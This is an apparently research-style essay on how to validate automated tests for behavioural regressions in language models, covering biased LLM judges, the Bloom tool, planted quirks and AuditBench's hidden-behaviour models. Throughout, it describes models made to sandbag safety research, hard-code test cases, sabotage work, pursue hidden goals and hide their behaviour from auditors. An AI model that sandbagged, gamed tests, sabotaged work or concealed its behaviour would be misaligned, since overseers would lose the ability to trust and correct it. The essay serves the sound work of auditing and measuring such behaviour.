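The correction can work even if the behaviour is more common in the test than in the labelled sample, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in both. A developer who labels only one version's transcripts and uses the estimated error rates for both versions can therefore get a misleading comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels put it 33.0 points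 behind.

The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies any error. Labelling each model's answers separately removed the confident wrong result but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Adjusting the human-labelled average with the judge's scores gave the right sign but overstated the gap at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends first estimating the judge's accuracy on each model and weakening the claim if it is low or differs between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows the judge's error rates to vary between groups of outputs, which would help in cases such as when the judge is inaccurate mainly on long replies.

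Even with a good judge, detecting small regressions requires many human labels. If people label 200 harmless transcripts from each version and the judge's specificity is near 95%, the difference between the two specificities has a margin of error of more than four points. That is larger than the three-point difference that produced a false regression in the table above. Crayton used 48 labelled responses per prompt to correct one comparison, which reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Rating all the relevant cases directly gave a difference of 7.0 points.

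For an uncommon behaviour, it is more efficient for people to read every transcript that the judge flags. In the flattery example, with a judge that is equally accurate on both versions, 1,000 scenarios per version would produce about 84 flags for the incumbent and 110 for the candidate. Readers who do not know which version produced each transcript could check all 194 and discard the false flags, leaving about 36 for the incumbent and 63 for the candidate. This removes the effect of unequal specificity but not of unequal sensitivity, although sensitivity would have to fall from 90% to about 51% on the candidate's transcripts to hide the whole increase. Reading some transcripts that scored just below the threshold would help show whether the judge has missed many cases.

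The developer should also label a random sample from each version, because a sample of difficult transcripts shows how the judge fails but not how often. Under Crayton's neutral prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct in a sample chosen for difficulty, compared with 96% in a balanced one.

### Who writes and acts out the scenarios

Even a perfect judge can score only the conversations it receives. The models that wrote political questions for Gupta and colleagues differed in the kind of question they asked as well as in partisan slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, mostly asked about policy. Kimi K2 also wrote more questions with a conservative charge than the others. The questions also changed with the settings. Giving Opus 4.1 two politically charged examples made its questions more charged in both directions, while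 directing it to the two parties' websites led it to write mostly neutral questions about policy.

A candidate that has become one-sided only on loaded questions could therefore pass a test written by GPT-5 and fail one written by Grok 4. Each result would be correct for the questions in that test, but neither would measure political bias in general. A developer who doesn't know which mix of questions is right can use scenarios from several models and report the results for each.

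The model that plays the user can also hide a difference between two models. GPT-5 nearly did this with the model instructed to grow more cheerful, where the gap was small because GPT-5 was weak at provoking the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that Opus 4.1 was better at drawing out behaviour in conversation and GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical environments.

Kendall's W measures how well the self-preference rankings of four Claude models agree when test settings change, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). W was 0.66 across numbers of example transcripts, 0.63 across conversation lengths and 0.38 across levels of evaluator reasoning. Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to examples and length, but the figures give only limited support for this. If one model always came last and the other three changed places at random, W would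 average about 0.7. The agreement across examples and lengths could therefore come almost entirely from Sonnet 4.5, which nearly always showed the least bias.

Random rankings across the four levels of reasoning effort would give an average W of 0.25, and the observed 0.38 is not significantly higher (p = 0.21). Sonnet 4.5 cannot have shown the least bias at every level, because W would then be at least 0.6. A developer comparing Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 could have reached opposite conclusions depending on how long the evaluator reasoned.

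### Agreement with another test

If two tests of the same behaviour agree, each gives some support to the other. Gupta and colleagues compared their self-preference results with those in the *system card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report Anthropic published with the model. Bloom ranked the four Claude models in the same order as the system card. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match only one time in 24, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure luck.

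However, the two tests shared much of their design. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom four example transcripts that imitated the system card's method, which was to show the model several items, mark one as its own, and ask it to pick the best. Bloom then generated more tests of that kind. Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and scored the answers, and it was also one of the four models being ranked. If the label leads some models to pick the marked item for another reason, such as taking the label as a hint about the right answer, both tests would wrongly count that choice as self-preference. The agreement is good evidence that Bloom can reproduce an existing test from examples, but weaker evidence that either test measures self-preference.

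When given no examples, Opus 4.1 generated a less direct design. For instance, models had to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method similar to Claude's. Agreement between this design and the system card would have been more informative, because the two share fewer weaknesses. Psychologists call agreement between different measures of one trait *convergent validity*, and it is most informative when the methods differ greatly.

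Scoring the same transcripts with a second judge is an easier check. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) did this for a test of deception by AI agents. The main comparisons kept the same direction under every alternative judge; for example, agents still deceived more when instructed to. But the measured rates changed, sometimes substantially, so switching judges might erase or reverse a small difference between model versions.

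Judges from different companies also don't make fully independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how correlated errors lead a judge to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The judge therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family, and underrates stronger ones. The paper recommends checking each combination of judge and tested model against known answers.

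### From a score to a claim

How much evidence a test needs depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *criterion*, which can be observed directly, from a *construct*, an abstract quality that can be measured only through indicators. Accuracy on a textbook's algebra problems is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. A score on those problems can support a claim about accuracy but be far from enough to support one about reasoning. In a regression test, the claim that the candidate praised more of these 200 poems is close to what the test observed. To claim that the candidate is more sycophantic, the developer also needs evidence from other subjects and other kinds of pressure, and evidence that the score does not just measure something else.

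Test designers often give no evidence that their tests measure the intended behaviour. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity and 35.2% were compared with other tests of similar phenomena. Most (78.2%) included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Automatic generation adds another difficulty. In Bloom, a model expands the developer's short description of the behaviour into a longer account that guides the later stages. If that account confuses flattery with politeness, the scenarios and the judge may both repeat the mistake, and their agreement would hide it. Someone should therefore check the account before the test runs.

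A valid test also needs *discriminant validity*, meaning that its score should not change when only a related quality changes. In Bloom's sabotage test, for example, the system prompt explicitly tells the model to carry out a harmful side task in secret, and Gupta and colleagues state that they want to measure ability rather than the model's own motivation. A candidate that has become better at long tasks or at following instructions could therefore score higher without being any more inclined to sabotage its users' work. Someone who saw only the test's name and the higher score might easily conclude that the candidate was more inclined to do so.

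An improved score can be just as ambiguous. When Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason, its self-preference score fell because it more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, not because it chose more evenly among the options. Declining may be right for a neutral judge, but the lower score doesn't show whether the model would still favour itself where the conflict is less obvious. A developer could test this by removing the labels, using entries that differ only in whether they resemble the model's own style, and counting refusals separately from choices.

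## What does detecting a planted regression show?

Human readers can check whether a judge scored a transcript correctly, but they cannot tell how often an ordinary model shows a behaviour across all the situations a test should cover. Gupta and colleagues call this missing ground truth a key challenge in interpreting Bloom's results. Comparing Bloom with an existing benchmark does not solve the problem, because the scenarios differ and small changes in the prompt can change a model's behaviour. Researchers therefore plant a regression in a copy of the model and run the test on the copy and the original. The exact rates remain unknown, but the altered copy should show the behaviour more often, so a valid test should report a positive D.

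### The premises of the argument

A developer who trusts a test on the next update because it found a planted regression relies on four premises:

1. The alteration made the target behaviour more common than it was in the original model.
2. The test measured a difference larger than chance would explain.
3. The target behaviour caused that difference, rather than a side effect of the alteration or something the tester knew about it.
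4. Natural regressions resemble the planted one in the respects that made it detectable, such as its size and the situations in which it appears.

Researchers can check the alteration, the measured difference and its cause within the experiment. The claim that the planted regression resembles natural ones concerns updates outside the experiment, so it needs separate evidence, such as a record of how the test performed on real regressions. Detecting more planted regressions of the same kind does not provide that evidence, because a test could detect them all and still miss regressions in real updates.

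### Ten behaviours planted by instruction

Gupta and colleagues planted ten behaviours, or quirks, by adding instructions to the system prompt of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7. The quirks included flattery, emotional bonding with users, moral concern for inanimate objects, and *research sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing AI safety research poorly. For each quirk, they used Bloom to run 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instruction, and repeated this three times. They hid the instruction from the models that played the user and judged the transcripts. Bloom clearly separated the instructed model from the uninstructed one for nine of the ten quirks.

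Ten quirks are a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all the quirks someone might plant this way, nine successes would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The number of conversations also limits which differences Bloom could find. With 150 independent conversations per model, a test can reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 22%, but it would detect the rise in flattery from the earlier example, from 4% to 7%, only about one time in five.

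Bloom missed one quirk, self-promotion, in which a model talks up its own abilities. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the model promoted itself about as often without the instruction as with it. If so, Bloom's result was correct, because the instruction had failed to create a difference for it to detect.

However, the two models may differ in situations that the scenarios did not cover. Bloom's automatic summaries describe both models as promoting themselves when prompted to, in one case by direct requests to compare themselves with human alternatives. Most models would probably praise themselves a little if asked why they were better than a human consultant. The instructed model, unlike the original, might also do so in response to an unrelated request, such as one for a soup recipe. In that case, the regression would have been planted successfully, but a test built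 around direct comparisons could not detect it.

Readers who don't know which model is which could check whether the planting worked by comparing the models' replies to ordinary requests. They should do this before the test runs. If researchers check only after the test misses the regression, they can blame every miss on the planting, and no result would count against the test.

The choice of original model made a gap between the original and altered models more likely. Where Gupta and colleagues knew that Sonnet 4 already showed a quirk, they used Sonnet 3.7 instead. The experiment needed a gap, but a developer testing for regressions cannot choose an existing model that lacks the behaviour. Bloom also distinguished the models on some quirks that were already common in the original. One was *hard-coding test cases*, which means writing a program that returns the expected answers to known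 tests without solving the problem. According to Bloom's summary, 42% of the unaltered model's transcripts showed high susceptibility to this. Distinguishing the models on such a quirk is better evidence for a regression test than detecting behaviour that the original never shows.

The check is also partly circular. Gupta and colleagues used the same written description to generate the test and to instruct the altered model. If that description failed to separate flattery from politeness, the same mistake would affect the altered model, the scenarios and the judge, and Bloom would pass the check without measuring flattery. Passing therefore shows that Bloom can turn a description into matching scenarios and scores, but not that the description captures what worries the developer. In one version of the experiment, Bloom also received example transcripts from the altered model, which tied the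 test even more closely to the planted behaviour, but it did about as well without them.

Using two people would reduce the circularity. One could write the instruction for the altered model, and the other could describe the behaviour for the test without seeing that instruction, perhaps working from users' complaints.

### Telling two models apart and naming the difference

The ten quirks came from an earlier project. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an evaluation agent that designs, codes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, then analyses the results. The agent succeeded in 88% of runs, meaning that its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent ran five times on each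 of ten models altered through their system prompts. If the 88% covers those 50 runs, six failed.

Anthropic reports that the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on Anthropic's report, counts seven behaviours as successes and three (self-promotion, research sandbagging and hard-coding test cases) as failures. This is compatible with the agent's average success rate of 88% across runs. If all six failed runs were among the 15 on those three behaviours, the agent still succeeded in nine of the 15, so it was unreliable on these behaviours rather than unable to detect them. A developer worried about research sandbagging needs the result for that behaviour, because the average is too optimistic.

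Bloom later separated the models on research sandbagging and hard-coding, so automatic tests can detect both behaviors when researchers plant them by instruction. The agent therefore probably failed on these two behaviors because of its tests, and Boyer lists small samples and unrealistic prompts among the tests' weaknesses. Both tools had trouble with self-promotion, which is consistent with the instruction having changed little.

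Anthropic also says that 88% of the agent's tests measure "what they're supposed to", but the scoring doesn't show this. For example, an instruction to sandbag research might also make the model's programs shorter, and a test that measured only length would then separate the two models.

Researchers can check for this by running every test on every altered model. The flattery test should flag the flattering model but not the one that defends inanimate objects. Ten tests and ten altered models make 100 combinations, and only the ten matching ones should show a large rise. The exceptions are related behaviours, such as flattery and deference to users, where the test for one may also show a rise in the model altered for the other.

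Pope and colleagues tested more directly whether their method could identify a planted change. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. For each persona, they used only replies to prompts about the other 35, so the method had to detect planted agreeableness, for example, in replies about unrelated traits. They repeated the experiment four times per persona with fresh samples. A separate model judged whether each description the method produced matched the planted persona. This model's verdicts agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another.

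The method recovered the persona in all 144 runs, where recovery meant that at least one of the 35 unrelated topics produced a matching description. On average, 65% of the topics (about 23) did. The mean AUC was 0.94 on the topic where the method found the difference and 0.88 on the other topics.

On average, 34.6 of the 35 topics produced a description that passed the statistical test. About 23 of these descriptions named the planted persona, and about 12 did not. Most of the 12 described related but less specific traits, and they had a mean AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the matching ones. A description can thus distinguish two models very well without naming the change that made them different. With a real update, the developer would not know the true change in advance, and so could not check which descriptions named it.

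The perfect record also applies only to changes that are easy to see. Pope and colleagues chose the 36 personas from 135 because many of the others do not reliably show up in free text. Detecting all 36 makes a detection rate below about 92% unlikely for personas like these. The four repetitions show that the results are stable, but they do not add new kinds of change.

The planted differences were also much larger than some real ones. After the Harry Potter unlearning, for example, the confirmed differences on BOLD had a mean AUC of 0.588. The number of replies needed to confirm a difference is roughly proportional to 1/(AUC − 0.5)², so a difference of that size needs about 25 times as many replies as one with an AUC of 0.94.

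### Side effects of planting by training

Kempf and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned, and fine-tuning can change much more than the intended behaviour. The model trained on risky financial advice gave noticeably more harmful advice than its original in only 17 of 500 pairs of replies (3.4%), and the judge picked the fine-tuned model in all 17. A judge guessing at random would do this about once in 131,000 attempts, so the finding is secure even though the behaviour was rare on these prompts.

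The same fine-tuning also cut the average reply from 496 tokens to 68. One of the two diffing methods described this change, which applied to 82.6% of the pairs. A developer who read the descriptions in order of frequency would read about the shorter replies long before the harmful advice. The list did include the planted change, but someone still had to recognise it as the important one.

When the model was trained to silently assume that the user is a woman, both methods missed the assumption and reported side effects instead. The fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed replies, and sometimes repeated itself or stopped before finishing. One method also reported that it invented more facts. The replies differed in this respect in 26.5% of the pairs, and in 72% of those the difference was in the predicted direction.

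This result was a miss, because the planted change was the assumption about gender. It would count as a success if the experiment asked only whether the two models differed. But a developer who saw the report might retrain the model to give longer, complete replies and conclude that the problem was gone, even though the model still made the assumption.

This miss is harder to excuse than Bloom's result on self-promotion because it came largely from the prompts' poor coverage. Few prompts suited the assumption, and even on those it appeared only rarely and inconsistently.

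A second fine-tuned copy would help separate planted changes from side effects. Researchers could train it for as long on examples of the same length and style but without the planted behaviour. If both copies give shorter replies than the original, the shortening probably comes from the training procedure. A test sensitive to the planted behaviour should also give different results for the two copies.

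### What a good planted test needs

Planting a regression is more informative if researchers vary its strength and measure that strength independently. For *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, Anthropic scored the strength of each planted behaviour from 1 to 10 and confirmed that it was above the original model's level before any audit began. Measuring the strength first prevents later arguments about whether the planting worked. It also lets researchers look for the weakest change a test can detect, which is more useful to a developer than a single success with a strong change.

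Researchers can easily produce a weak change of known size by mixing transcripts from the original and altered models. Suppose human readers find flattery in 4% of the original model's transcripts and 79% of the altered model's. If the researchers send a random 4% of scenarios to the altered model and the rest to the original, the expected rate rises to 4% + 0.04 × 75 points, or 7%. They can then run the whole test on this mixture many times and count how often it detects the rise. Ren and Ahn used a similar idea when they planted defects in an agent's logs. But such a mixture contains a few blatant cases, so it cannot show whether the judge would notice mild flattery spread over many conversations. Testing for that requires an altered model with milder instructions.

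Blinding prevents testers from using knowledge of the planted change. In one blind audit, Anthropic prepared five models. It had trained three to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, and the other two were harmless controls. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. An auditor who knew that three models had been trained to sabotage would get this right by guessing one time in ten. The sabotaging models did not hide their behaviour, so the audit covered only the easiest kind of case.

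Blinding can also fail by accident. Boyer notes that another Anthropic agent, built to search for any kind of worrying behaviour, sometimes used the altered model's system instructions to uncover the planted behaviour. A regression caused by training leaves no such instructions to find, so hiding the instructions from the tester is not enough if the altered model will repeat them when asked.

Controls are essential because a test that flagged every model would find every planted regression. The two controls in the sabotage audit are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a procedure that wrongly flagged 70% of harmless models would still clear both about 9% of the time. Some controls should be exact copies of the original, like those Google DeepMind gave its diffing agent. Others should have a harmless change, such as a different tone, because real updates nearly always change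 something and a useful test can't treat every change as a regression.

The planted changes should also include some that the test's author did not have in mind. If a flattery test's examples all concern poems, researchers could plant flattery about medical decisions. For a wider search, they can leave the planted behaviour unspecified, as Anthropic did with its agent that searches for any worrying behaviour. This agent found seven of the ten quirks, but only by producing many transcripts for a person to review. Boyer reports that the agent tried each of 255 starting instructions twice, and that Anthropic kept the 60 most worrying conversations. Hard-coding may have been difficult to find partly because the agent's coding problems were fairly easy, and a model is less likely to fake a solution to a problem it can solve.

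Success in such a search depends heavily on the effort allowed and the scoring. In a separate test, an Anthropic agent looked for the hidden goal of a specially trained model. A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time, and combining findings from many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%. In AuditBench, an agent may submit up to ten candidate behaviours and succeeds if any of them matches the planted one. A developer who reads only the first candidate should expect a lower success rate.

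Finally, researchers should hold back some planted changes until they have finished building the test. Anthropic warns that its results on the hidden-goal exercise may be unrepresentative because it used the exercise both to develop its agents and to measure their performance. Researchers who reuse the ten quirks run the same risk, because they can adjust a new tool until it finds all ten without making it better at finding other quirks.

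### Why a failure counts for more than a success

A test that misses a large, obvious change will probably miss small or hidden ones too, but a test that finds the obvious change may still miss the others. Missing an obvious planted regression is therefore stronger evidence about a test than finding one. In an invented example, a developer thinks a test is equally likely to be good or poor, where a good test would catch most natural regressions of some kind. The table shows how the result of a single planted check should change the developer's 50% estimate that the test is good.

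| Planted change | Chance that a good test finds it | Chance that a poor test finds it | Chance the test is good after a success | Chance the test is good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Subtle | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Finding the obvious change barely raises the estimate, because most poor tests would find it too, but missing it is strong evidence against the test. Finding the subtle change is much more informative, which is the main reason to plant changes of several strengths. The figures assume that a test which catches natural regressions usually catches planted ones. If the two kinds have little in common, even a subtle planted change is a poor measure of the test's value.

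Detecting additional obvious changes provides less evidence than the same number of independent checks would. Gupta and colleagues planted all ten quirks through the system prompt and used each quirk's description to generate its test, so a weakness in that procedure could affect all ten results. Ten independent successes would raise the estimate from 50% to about 95%, but ten successes from this shared procedure should raise it less.

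A failure to detect the planted regression counts against the test only if the planted behaviour appeared in situations the test was meant to cover. Once an independent check has confirmed this, the developer can look for the cause. If human readers find the behaviour in the transcripts but the judge does not, the problem is the judge. If the readers don't find it either, the scenarios or the simulated user failed to bring it out. If the judge flags it more often in the altered model but the difference is not significant, the test needs more scenarios.

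Detecting a planted regression is the minimum a developer should require of a test before using it. The result applies only to the configuration that passed. For example, Bloom barely detected the planted cheerfulness when GPT-5 played the user. A developer who replaces the evaluator or the judge should therefore repeat the planted checks before using the new configuration to compare an incumbent with a candidate.

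## How do planted regressions in language models differ from natural ones?

Researchers make planted regressions clear enough to check, while ordinary training can change behaviour in ways that are subtle, scattered or hard to describe. A detection rate measured on planted regressions applies to natural ones only to the extent that the two kinds are similar.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one natural change. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. A reward meant to encourage a playful style also favoured creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than replies to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted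 for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which makes goblins about 78 times as frequent in a Nerdy response as in any other. But the habit also spread beyond Nerdy during training, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them.

OpenAI discovered that GPT-5.1 was mentioning goblins more often while investigating user complaints that the model was overfamiliar, not through a failing test. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check, which found that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. A test could easily miss even an increase this large. If one reply in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the update (an invented figure), detecting the increase with 80% power would take about 96,000 replies from each version. Counting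 a word in stored conversations is easy, but nobody had a reason to choose "goblin" beforehand.

Other natural changes are large. When GPT-4 switched from calling numbers prime to calling them composite, almost every answer changed. The known cases can't show how common faint and large changes are, because there are too few of them and they depend too much on what people happened to notice.

### Ways of planting a change

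The quickest way to plant a behaviour is to describe it in the system prompt, as Gupta and colleagues did for their ten quirks. Such changes are often strong. Pope and colleagues obtained a mean AUC of 0.94 for personas planted this way, against 0.63 to 0.74 for reasoning distillation and knowledge editing, though the underlying models also differed. Instructed changes also spill over easily. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. Their instructed models showed the quirk in up to 12.5% of replies to unrelated prompts, while their trained models showed it in at most 1%.

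Training puts the behaviour into the model itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to create its 56 models with hidden behaviours. The first trains a model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second trains a model on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 has the behaviour. A system prompt then tells the trained model that it is PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour.

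| Source of the change | Strength and breadth | Trigger | Typical side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Often strong; spills into unrelated replies | Whatever the instruction states | The model may reveal the instruction |
| Demonstrations | Strongest in conversations like the examples | Situations in the examples | Changes in length, style or fluency |
| Documents | Varies; may depend on the model adopting the described identity | Situations in the documents | Repeats text from the documents |
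| Ordinary training | From a slight shift to a reversed default answer | Often unknown until someone investigates | Arrives with many intended changes |

Researchers can name a planted behaviour before the test begins, because they had to describe it to plant it. They also usually plant it in an otherwise unchanged model. In an ordinary update, a developer must pick out the regression from the improvements and neutral changes.

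*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) gives three reasons why training on one narrow subject may not resemble ordinary training. The training doesn't constrain how the model behaves on other subjects, so odd behaviour can develop there. It can also make the subject too prominent in the model's internal activity. Finally, what the model learns may fail when the context changes. Slocum encountered the second problem when planting false facts in models for an auditing exercise. The models brought up the facts in loosely related conversations, which made the exercise too easy.

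Cloud and Slocum also note that models in real use are sometimes trained narrowly. OpenAI's fine-tuning service has let customers train models on their own narrow data and deploy them, and a change planted the same way is a fair imitation of a regression in such a model. The later training of frontier models is also much narrower than their initial training on web text, though usually broader than a researcher's few thousand examples about one quirk.

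### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training a model on a narrow subject can leave a mark so strong that a researcher can recognise the subject even while the model reads unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged each model's internal activity across the passages and subtracted one average from the other. They translated the difference into words, and they added a magnified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered everyday requests.

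For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". With the difference magnified, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its original. The agent identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the internal results did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. The first agent identified specific details well for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

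The traces seem to come from overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. Since every example concerns the same subject, the model can improve its predictions by treating all text as if it were about that subject. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left few traces or none.

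A tool that compares internal activity could therefore find nearly every narrowly trained model and still be poor at finding natural regressions. Tests based only on replies, such as Bloom, cannot use these traces directly. The 39% figure is more relevant to them, because it shows that an agent that could question both versions still failed to identify the subject of most of the training.

### Detection rates in AuditBench

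*AuditBench* shows how much a detection rate can depend on the way researchers plant a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in separate models, using demonstrations in some and documents in others. They then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, either by having it imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour or by using KTO, which also penalised confessions. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

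An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. Averaged across its tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with KTO, although both sets of models had the same 14 behaviours. A report that the agent "finds about half of hidden behaviours" would therefore hold only for the first set.

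Both the planting and the concealment differ between those two figures, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of either alone. When both kinds of model had the milder concealment, an agent that could only chat succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models and about 34% on demonstration-trained ones. The planting method mattered much more for some other tools. One has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, much as it did when training on documents. With an automated version of this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment. The tool helped only modestly on demonstration-trained models, and that gain largely disappeared after KTO.

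A tool can find a planted regression by recovering the training data instead of observing the behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could make the model write the *user's* messages. The model had seen many users in training who said they worked at Anthropic, so it invented similar ones. A natural regression that affected one group of customers might leave no such clue.

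The agent could also question only the altered model, so it had no direct way to tell a planted behaviour from one the original already had. A regression test can compare the two models, which should make its task easier. In experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, tools that read a model's internal activity generally did better with access to the original, if they found anything at all. The *AuditBench* rates are therefore a poor forecast of how often a regression test would succeed, even on the same planted behaviours.

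Some of the models may also have shown their behaviour too weakly to be fair tests. Sheshadri and colleagues based their main results on a Llama model, and all its altered versions showed their behaviours more than the original did. They also released versions of the smaller Qwen 3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two conditions in advance for using these Qwen models. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and the confidence interval for its increase over the original had to be entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of 13 Qwen models passed. These conditions ensure that the change is clear, but they exclude small changes, such as a rise in flattery from 4% to 7%.

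### Damaged models and leaked training text

Planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compared several public sets of model organisms, including *AuditBench*, with their original models. Most had become much less consistent in their preferences between options. Many had also become worse at following instructions, even where their scores on a general knowledge test had barely changed. A regression test might detect this damage and wrongly get credit for finding the planted behaviour.

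The document-trained Qwen models also repeated material from their training. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions without telling the models that they were PRISM-4, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 that did, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those (roughly 3% of all completions) described the model's hidden quirk as an established fact. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise. A judge that reads such an answer can name the quirk without seeing the model flatter anyone.

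One of *AuditBench*'s developers replied that the core results came from the Llama models and that the team had made little use of the Qwen models. The team had also trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format, which probably explains why one of them used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. The reply does not explain the leaked text. The Llama models may leak text too, since the tool that has a model continue raw text worked so well on the Llama models trained on documents.

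Another researcher objected that some of the supposed damage is to be expected, since a model trained to be poetic will follow precise instructions less well, and that poorer prediction of web text is not clearly a fault in a chatbot. This is a reasonable point about what the models are for, but a regression test may still flag the poetic model for failing to follow instructions.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a clearer side effect themselves. In 20.3% of the transcripts sampled from their first round of investigations, the model continued a reply by writing an imaginary user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from KTO models. The cause was an error in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Three of the retrained models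 kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests, but sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts.

Measuring only the planted behaviour would not reveal such damage. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models with the same false beliefs about baking. Both showed these beliefs 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself.

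Damage doesn't always make a planted behaviour easier to find. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to give answers biased by the patient's gender, age or race. Gender-biased models with better general chat quality showed fewer signs of the bias in their internal activity (a rank correlation of −0.40), while race-biased models with better medical accuracy showed more (+0.49). So a developer can't correct a detection rate for damage simply by lowering it.

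### When the mix of changes differs

Even if planted changes of each type were as easy to detect as natural ones, the overall detection rate could mislead, because the mix of types may differ between planted and natural changes. In the invented example below, a test finds nearly all broad, strong changes, half of the narrow ones that need a trigger, and few of the small, diffuse ones. The researchers plant mostly broad, strong changes because these are the easiest to create and confirm.

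| Type of change | Detection rate | Share of planted changes | Share of natural regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and strong | 98% | 80% | 10% |
| Narrow, with a trigger | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| Small and diffuse | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| **Overall detection rate** | | **86%** | **31%** |

Each overall rate is the average of the detection rates, weighted by the shares. For the natural regressions, it is 0.10 × 98% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.60 × 10%, or about 31%. A developer who relied on the planted result would expect to miss 14 of every 100 natural regressions but would miss 69.

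Reporting the detection rate for each type of regression lets developers apply their own weights. Even if they don't know how common each type is among natural regressions, they can see how much the overall rate depends on the mix. In this example, the overall rate falls by 8.8 percentage points for every ten percentage points of share that shift from broad, strong changes to small, diffuse ones.

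But the detection rate for a rarely planted type will be very uncertain. With 100 planted changes in the proportions above, only five are small and diffuse. The test would miss all five about 59% of the time, and missing all five is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 45%. The overall rate for natural regressions could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 52%, even if the other two rates were known exactly. The researchers would learn more by planting many more small, diffuse changes and far fewer obvious ones.

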